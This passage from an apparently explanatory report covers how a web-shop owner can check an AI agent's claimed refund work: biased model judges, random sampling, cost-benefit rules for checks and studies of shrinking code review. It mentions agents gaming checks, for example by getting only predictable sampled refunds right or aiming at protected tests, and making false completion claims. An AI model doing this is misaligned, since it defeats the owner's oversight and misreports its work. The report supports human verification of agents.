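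Li also found that judges accepted more failed changes from stronger agents. Stronger agents' failures tend to look more convincing, so a judge that worked well last year may miss more of them now. The study has one author, and its research repository was private when the study came out, so others can't yet check the details.

A judge may also favour its own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models grade answers to programming problems whose correct grades were known from tests. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge overall, but it was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. The ratio was below 2 for nine of the 12 models. On medical conversations, where grading is more subjective, this bias changed models' scores by up to 10 points. In another test, a majority vote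 among models from five families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

Model judges can also share blind spots that a vote won't reveal. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five models with three people. On answer quality, agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement among the people, but on two more subjective rubrics it was only 58% and 66% as high. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clearer rubrics made models agree more with one another, but not with people. If three models all rate the agent's policy advice highly, the owner may have learned only that models tend to rate such advice highly.

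In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the experts later named, but listed them among minor complaints. The AI reviewers usually gave a verdict of "Weak Reject", which was milder than the experts' verdict, and one outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts. Since both papers were poor, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

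A reviewing model is more useful for finding faults in the work than for deciding whether to accept it. It should come from a different developer than the agent's model and point to a specific passage for each fault. A person with relevant experience can then decide which faults matter.

### Questioning the agent and waiting for results

The owner can question the agent about details, much as an examiner questions a student about an essay. For example, the owner could ask which complaint argued most strongly against the new policy, then read that complaint. The owner should suspend the agent's access to the files before asking, because otherwise a correct answer may only show that the agent looked it up. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the agent skipped the complaint, since the harness may have condensed the text to save space.

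There is little evidence on how well such questions work. Smyth and colleagues left them out so that agents would be less likely to suspect a test. Asking about weaknesses may be more productive. When agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study first declared their papers finished, they also reported that their own reviews still recommended rejection and listed what they would do with more time.

When an agent advises a shop owner to change a policy, the owner can test the advice itself only by waiting to see the results. Before the change, the owner can ask the agent to predict how many complaints the shop will receive under the old and new policies. The owner can then apply the new policy to half the customers, chosen at random, and compare complaints from the two groups.

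Results can take a long time to show how good the work was. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) asked four agents to predict all 104 matches of the tournament. The best agent made only three more correct predictions than the worst, partly because all four followed the betting odds closely and made the same pick in 92% of matches. A shop has even less data. If it normally gets 30 complaints a month, chance alone will often change that number by five or six, so a fall to 26 would show very little.

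### What the owner still has to take on trust

The transcript and the complaints system are good evidence that the agent read every complaint. Planted complaints and a repeated sample can show how well the agent recognises problems the owner already knows about. The owner still has to trust that the agent would have noticed a problem nobody thought to plant or ask about. Reading some of the complaints reduces the risk of missing such a problem, but the owner would have to read all of them to stop relying on the agent.

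The advice to change the refund policy requires more trust. The owner can confirm the figures behind it, and an experienced shopkeeper can compare it with an employee's proposal and say whether the reasoning is convincing. But the shopkeeper may also be wrong about how customers will react. Until a trial produces results, the owner has to trust the agent's forecast and trust that the agent didn't overlook a better option. No evidence can settle how much customers' goodwill is worth to the shop, so the owner has to decide that.

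The owner can limit the cost of misplaced trust by announcing the new policy as a three-month trial.

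## What checking costs and who pays for it

Running every check described so far could take the web-shop owner longer than doing the job by hand. The owner has to decide which checks are worth the time and whether someone else should do some of them.

The evidence an agent supplies determines how much checking is left to the user. If the agent reports only "done", the user has to do all of it. A long transcript contains far more information, but the user has to read it. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) labelled every step in 96 transcripts of web agents. On average, a transcript had about 12 steps, of which only 3 helped to verify the answer. The rest were failed attempts, scrolling and similar overhead. In the paper's user study, people who had the answer, the source links and the transcript took an average of 168 seconds to judge one answer correctly.

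When anyone can rerun a check, the work falls on the person who builds it. The owner might spend 20 minutes writing a program that compares the payment provider's list with the saved list of customers, then reuse it for every later batch of refunds. Someone still has to make sure the program tests the right thing, and *Research with AI Agents* (2026) argues that automated checks shift human work towards this task.

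The table compares the main kinds of evidence. M marks a measured entry, and J marks a judgement:

| Evidence | Cost to produce | Cost to check | Cost to fake | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bare "done" | Almost nothing (J) | As much as checking the whole job unaided (J) | Almost nothing (J) | Little: a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.3 to 2.8 in Advani's data (M) |
| The harness's transcript | Almost nothing once the harness keeps one (J) | Nearly 3 minutes for one web answer (M) | High if the agent can't reach the storage (J) | Which tools the agent called and what they returned (J) |
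| A screenshot the agent chose | Seconds (J) | Seconds to look at, minutes to compare with the data (J) | Low: the agent can pick the one page that works (J) | What one page displayed (J) |
| Signed receipts | 12 milliseconds per response in Basu's test, 85 per tool call in Zhou's (M) | Seconds, with a program (J) | High without the key (J) | That the signer recorded these calls (J) |
| A CI run with protected tests | Hours to write good tests, minutes per run (J) | A minute (J) | High, unless the agent can aim at the tests (J) | That one version passes; METR's maintainers would have refused about half of such changes (M) |
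| A query of the provider's records | 20 minutes once, then almost nothing (J) | 5 minutes (J) | Very high (J) | Which refunds the provider paid (J) |

The most useful evidence in the table is hard to fake and easy to check. The query meets both conditions, but only because the provider already keeps the records.

### When a check is worth its cost

Jarmak argues that verifying an agent's work must be cheaper than accepting it uncritically. Accepting takes one click, so this is possible only if the price of accepting includes the mistakes that get through. A simple rule makes the comparison. The owner should check if:

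chance of failure × chance the check finds it × loss > cost of the check + expected cost of false alarms

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a job contains a serious mistake, which would cost the shop 2,000 euros. A half-hour check finds 80% of such mistakes, and the owner's time is worth 50 euros an hour:

10% × 80% × 2,000 euros = 160 euros

The check takes 25 euros' worth of time. Suppose 90% of jobs are sound, the check wrongly flags one in ten of those, and each false alarm costs 20 euros to clear up. False alarms then add an average of 1.80 euros per check (90% × 10% × 20), so the check is still clearly worthwhile.

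If the mistake would cost only 100 euros, the same check returns 8 euros and the owner shouldn't run it on every job. The check breaks even at a loss of about 335 euros. The loss should include only what the owner avoids by finding the mistake early. If the repair costs 50 euros no matter when someone finds the mistake, those 50 euros don't count.

For the cheaper jobs, the owner can check a random one in ten, at an average cost of 2.50 euros per job. Catching mistakes this way saves an average of only 80 cents per job, so the sample is worthwhile only if the information it gives the owner is worth the other 1.70 euros. If an update to the agent raised the failure rate above about one in three, checking every job would again save more than it cost, but without a sample the owner might not notice the change. Some teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) do something similar, sending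 experts the work that a model judge scores with low confidence and sampling the rest at random.

Each further check is worth less than the one before. After the 2,000-euro job passes one check, the chance of a remaining mistake is a little over 2%. A second, independent check of the same quality is worth about 35 euros, and a third about 7. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) points out that deeper checks also tend to cost more, because they involve work such as repeating a calculation or consulting an expert.

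*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a similar model to work out how long to check. In its example, a mistake takes an average of 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, but takes up 600 minutes if it goes uncaught. Checking is then worthwhile whenever more than 5 / (600 − 10), or 0.85%, of drafts contain a mistake. If 10% do, the best length for a check is about 12 minutes.

In the model, a better agent saves checking time without making the finished work more accurate, because a sensible checker checks less when there are fewer mistakes. Accuracy improves only once the error rate falls below 0.85% and checking stops. This result depends on assuming that the chance of finding a mistake is the same in every minute of checking, and it holds only approximately under some of the alternatives Lijo tried.

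The owner seldom knows the failure rate, and it's safer to guess too high. In Lijo's example, someone who believes a 10% error rate is 1% spends about 12 minutes less per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the escaped mistakes are counted. Someone who overestimates the rate tenfold loses 7 minutes. Lijo also tested this on an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each brief against company filings. When he told it the drafts' error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate.

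### Sampling the 40 refunds

Suppose that 4 of the 40 refunds are missing and the owner looks up a random selection by hand. The selection reveals a problem only if it includes at least one of the four. If the owner inspects 21, the chance that all four are among the other 19 is:

(19 × 18 × 17 × 16) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) = 4.2%

So 21 inspections give a 95.8% chance of meeting a missing refund, while 20 give just under 95%. Rarer errors take even more work:

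| Missing refunds | Inspections for a 95% chance of meeting one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 21 |
| 3 | 25 |
| 1 | 38 |

Inspecting 21 refunds at a minute each takes 21 minutes and may find only one of the four that are missing. One query of the provider's records covers all 40 and lists every missing refund. Sampling makes more sense when a person has to judge each item, for example to decide whether the agent understood a complaint.

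These figures also assume that the agent can't predict which refunds will be sampled. Suppose the owner always inspects the ten largest refunds plus 11 others at random, and the agent makes sure those ten are right. The chance of finding at least one of the four missing refunds falls from 95.8% to 85.9%. If the agent can predict all 21 and makes sure they are right, the chance falls to zero, and a clean sample has a likelihood ratio of 1 instead of about 24.

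Even an agent that isn't trying to cheat might process the refunds from the top of the list and stop early. An owner who always checks the top would then see only finished work. The owner should therefore draw the sample at random after the agent has stopped, without using a script stored in the workspace.

### What happened to review when agents wrote more code

Few organisations seem to have expanded checking as fast as agents have expanded output. The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double pull requests per engineer.

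| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 (2.09 times as many) |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold and its pool of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The company met its target, which counted merged pull requests and didn't measure the change in review.

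The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones stayed flat, so quality didn't suddenly collapse. Some of the lost reviews may have been worth little. But this measure misses faults that nobody has noticed, and He and colleagues don't rule out that quality suffered. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related repositories from 224 organisations. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI use. Reviewers' comments per line of code also fell for pull requests without such traces, so people who wrote their own code got less attention too. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people made with AI received no outside review or comment.

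Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people with code review experience, and 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. If a change only reorganised code and had passed CI, 52.3% would probably accept it from a human without further explanation, but only 19.7% would probably do so from an AI. The researchers consider this gap an upper bound because of how they worded and ordered the questions. The survey and the repository records can both be accurate, since reviewers may be strict with the changes they examine while many others go through unexamined.

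Automated reviews also need checking. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers reported checking whether an AI reviewer's comments were valid.

There is less evidence on time, and it relies mostly on what people remember. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) asked developers about six tasks, and on average they reported spending less time on all of them except reviewing. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 18% of 67 answers about what added time when working with agents mentioned verifying their output, and some respondents said that prompting and reviewing could take more time than the agent had saved. It also takes time to resolve false claims, as in SWE-chat, and to finish code that has only passed its tests, as in METR's study.

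The need for review limits how much time even a perfect agent can save. When OpenAI announced GDPval, it said that models could do the benchmark's tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo contrasts this with the GDPval paper, where GPT-5's speedup is 1.12 to 1.39 times once an expert reviews every output and redoes the failures. Lijo calculates that review time alone would limit the speedup to 3.6 times, even if every output passed.

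### Faster reviewers, or only surer ones

Better-organised evidence speeds up checking but doesn't clearly make people better at finding mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology firm judged answers from a web agent, half of which were wrong. In one condition, they saw only the ordinary transcript. In the other, they also saw the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps.

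| | Transcript alone | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is about two verdicts out of 48, which could easily be chance. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because people who are sure of a wrong answer have little reason to look again. The display may have caused this rise by putting a green tick beside any requirement the agent marked as met, even when the agent was wrong.

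*HANSEL* gives people the pages the agent relied on, with the agent's filters and searches still in place. In a study of 14 people, it cut the average time for a correct verdict from 168 to 130 seconds. Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 82.1%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants still failed to submit the right answer about a third of the time.

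Including the AI's verdict in the display seems to affect how well people check its work. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), source passages and a model's explanations both made checking faster, but people shown explanations relied on the AI more and missed more of its errors. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several displays on hard fact-checking cases. Showing the evidence without the AI's verdict raised people's accuracy from 61.5% to 79.3% when the AI was right, and didn't lower it when the AI was wrong.

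Explanations didn't increase over-reliance in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), perhaps because participants also read the evidence. Of them, 64% opened both evidence passages for every claim. A busy shop owner probably wouldn't do that, so an owner who uses a model to match claims to records should read the cited record before looking at the model's label.

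### Who should pay

Users now do most of the checking, and they should keep doing some of it. Only the shop's owner knows what a missing refund would cost and what the job was meant to achieve. But many users have to build the same checks, and a single user can seldom learn an agent's failure rate. In Lijo's example, a user would have to check 352 drafts without finding a mistake to be 95% confident that checking is no longer worthwhile. A shop that gives an agent one such job a month would need 29 years to check that many.

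The agent's maker can spread the cost of checking over all its customers. It can build a harness that keeps logs out of the agent's reach, signs receipts and links each of the agent's claims to its record. It has a commercial reason to do so. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that businesses are less willing to buy an outside provider's work when it is expensive to verify, even if connecting the provider's agent is cheap. But the maker also profits when its agent only appears to succeed, so the user shouldn't accept the maker's verdict.

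A third party has less reason to favour the agent. It can measure failure rates on common tasks and publish them to every buyer, or keep records as the payment provider does. But someone has to pay it, and if the maker pays, it may prefer a lenient tester. The third party also can't know whether a particular customer of the web shop was owed money.

Users left to themselves won't necessarily check too little. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the cost of automating work will fall faster than the cost of verifying it, so some checks will be possible but not worth paying for. In the model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), firms don't necessarily buy too little verification, but when they share a risk from misbehaving agents, moving a little money from extra AI capacity to verification makes society better off. This supports shared funding for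 checking agents whose failures can harm people other than the user, but it hardly applies to an agent that might issue a wrong refund at one shop.

It is probably best for makers to pay for protected records and reusable checks, for third parties to measure failure rates, and for users to pay for checks that depend on their own losses. Within an organisation, whoever submits an agent's work should supply the evidence before asking a colleague to review it. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that reviewers take on when a submitter leaves out the reasons for a change, the evidence that it works or the name of someone who will maintain it. The submitter can usually supply this information with less effort than a reviewer would need to reconstruct it.

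### Cheap tasks don't need the same evidence

Demanding evidence can make an agent pointless for small jobs. If the owner asks for a clearer sentence on the returns page, collecting receipts and running tests would take longer than writing the sentence.

The demand for evidence can vary with the possible loss and with how easily someone can reverse the mistake. The owner can read the new sentence in ten seconds and restore the old one in a minute. Money refunded to the wrong person is much harder to recover, so the agent should provide evidence before it sends a refund. Reviewers already make such distinctions. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 73.6% of respondents would probably accept a low-risk cleanup by an AI without further explanation if it passed CI, compared with 5.4% for security-sensitive code.

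Someone still has to sort the tasks, and it shouldn't be the agent, which could label a risky job as minor. Even a reversible mistake can do harm if nobody notices it in time. A wrong price on one product page takes a minute to correct, but a hundred customers may have paid it before anyone notices. The owner can handle most of this by listing in advance the few actions that always require evidence, such as payments, deletions and changes to the checkout.

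### The decision on the web-shop report

The owner now has enough to decide on the agent's report. The times and results below are invented, and they continue from the records found earlier. The owner starts with the refunds, where a mistake would cost the most and the check is quick:

| Claim | What the owner does | Minutes | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 refunds went out | Compares the provider's list with the saved list | 5 | The provider paid 37 customers the right amount and rejected 3 refunds | Reject the claim |
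| It fixed the rounding bug | Reads the change, then recalculates ten affected refunds with the old and new code | 15 | All ten are wrong with the old code and right with the new | Accept |
| All 214 tests pass | Runs CI on the final version, with the tests saved before the job | 3 | 214 pass | Accept for this version |
| A card-network rule allows refunds this late | Reads the rule on the network's site and searches for deadlines | 6 | The rule covers these refunds | Accept |
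| It read every complaint | Compares the harness's transcript with the complaints system | 2 | The text of all 130 reached the model | Accept, but not as proof that it understood them |
| The refunds page shows the correct totals | Opens the live page once the new code is running | 2 | Not known yet | Wait |
| The shop should change its refund policy | Nothing today | 0 | No record can settle it | Decide separately |

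The owner spends one more minute comparing the report with the original request and finds that the note on the cause is missing. This brings the total to 34 minutes, or about 28 euros of the owner's time, including two minutes for the page check still to come but not the 20 minutes spent writing the reusable comparison program. If the job would have taken five hours by hand and took ten minutes to describe, the owner still spends only about a seventh as much time on it.

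The owner puts the repaired code into service and accepts the 37 refunds, but doesn't accept the job as finished. The agent still has to write the note and find out why the provider rejected three refunds. It may retry only those three orders, because rerunning the whole batch could pay 37 customers twice. When it reports that it has finished, the owner runs the comparison with the provider's list again.
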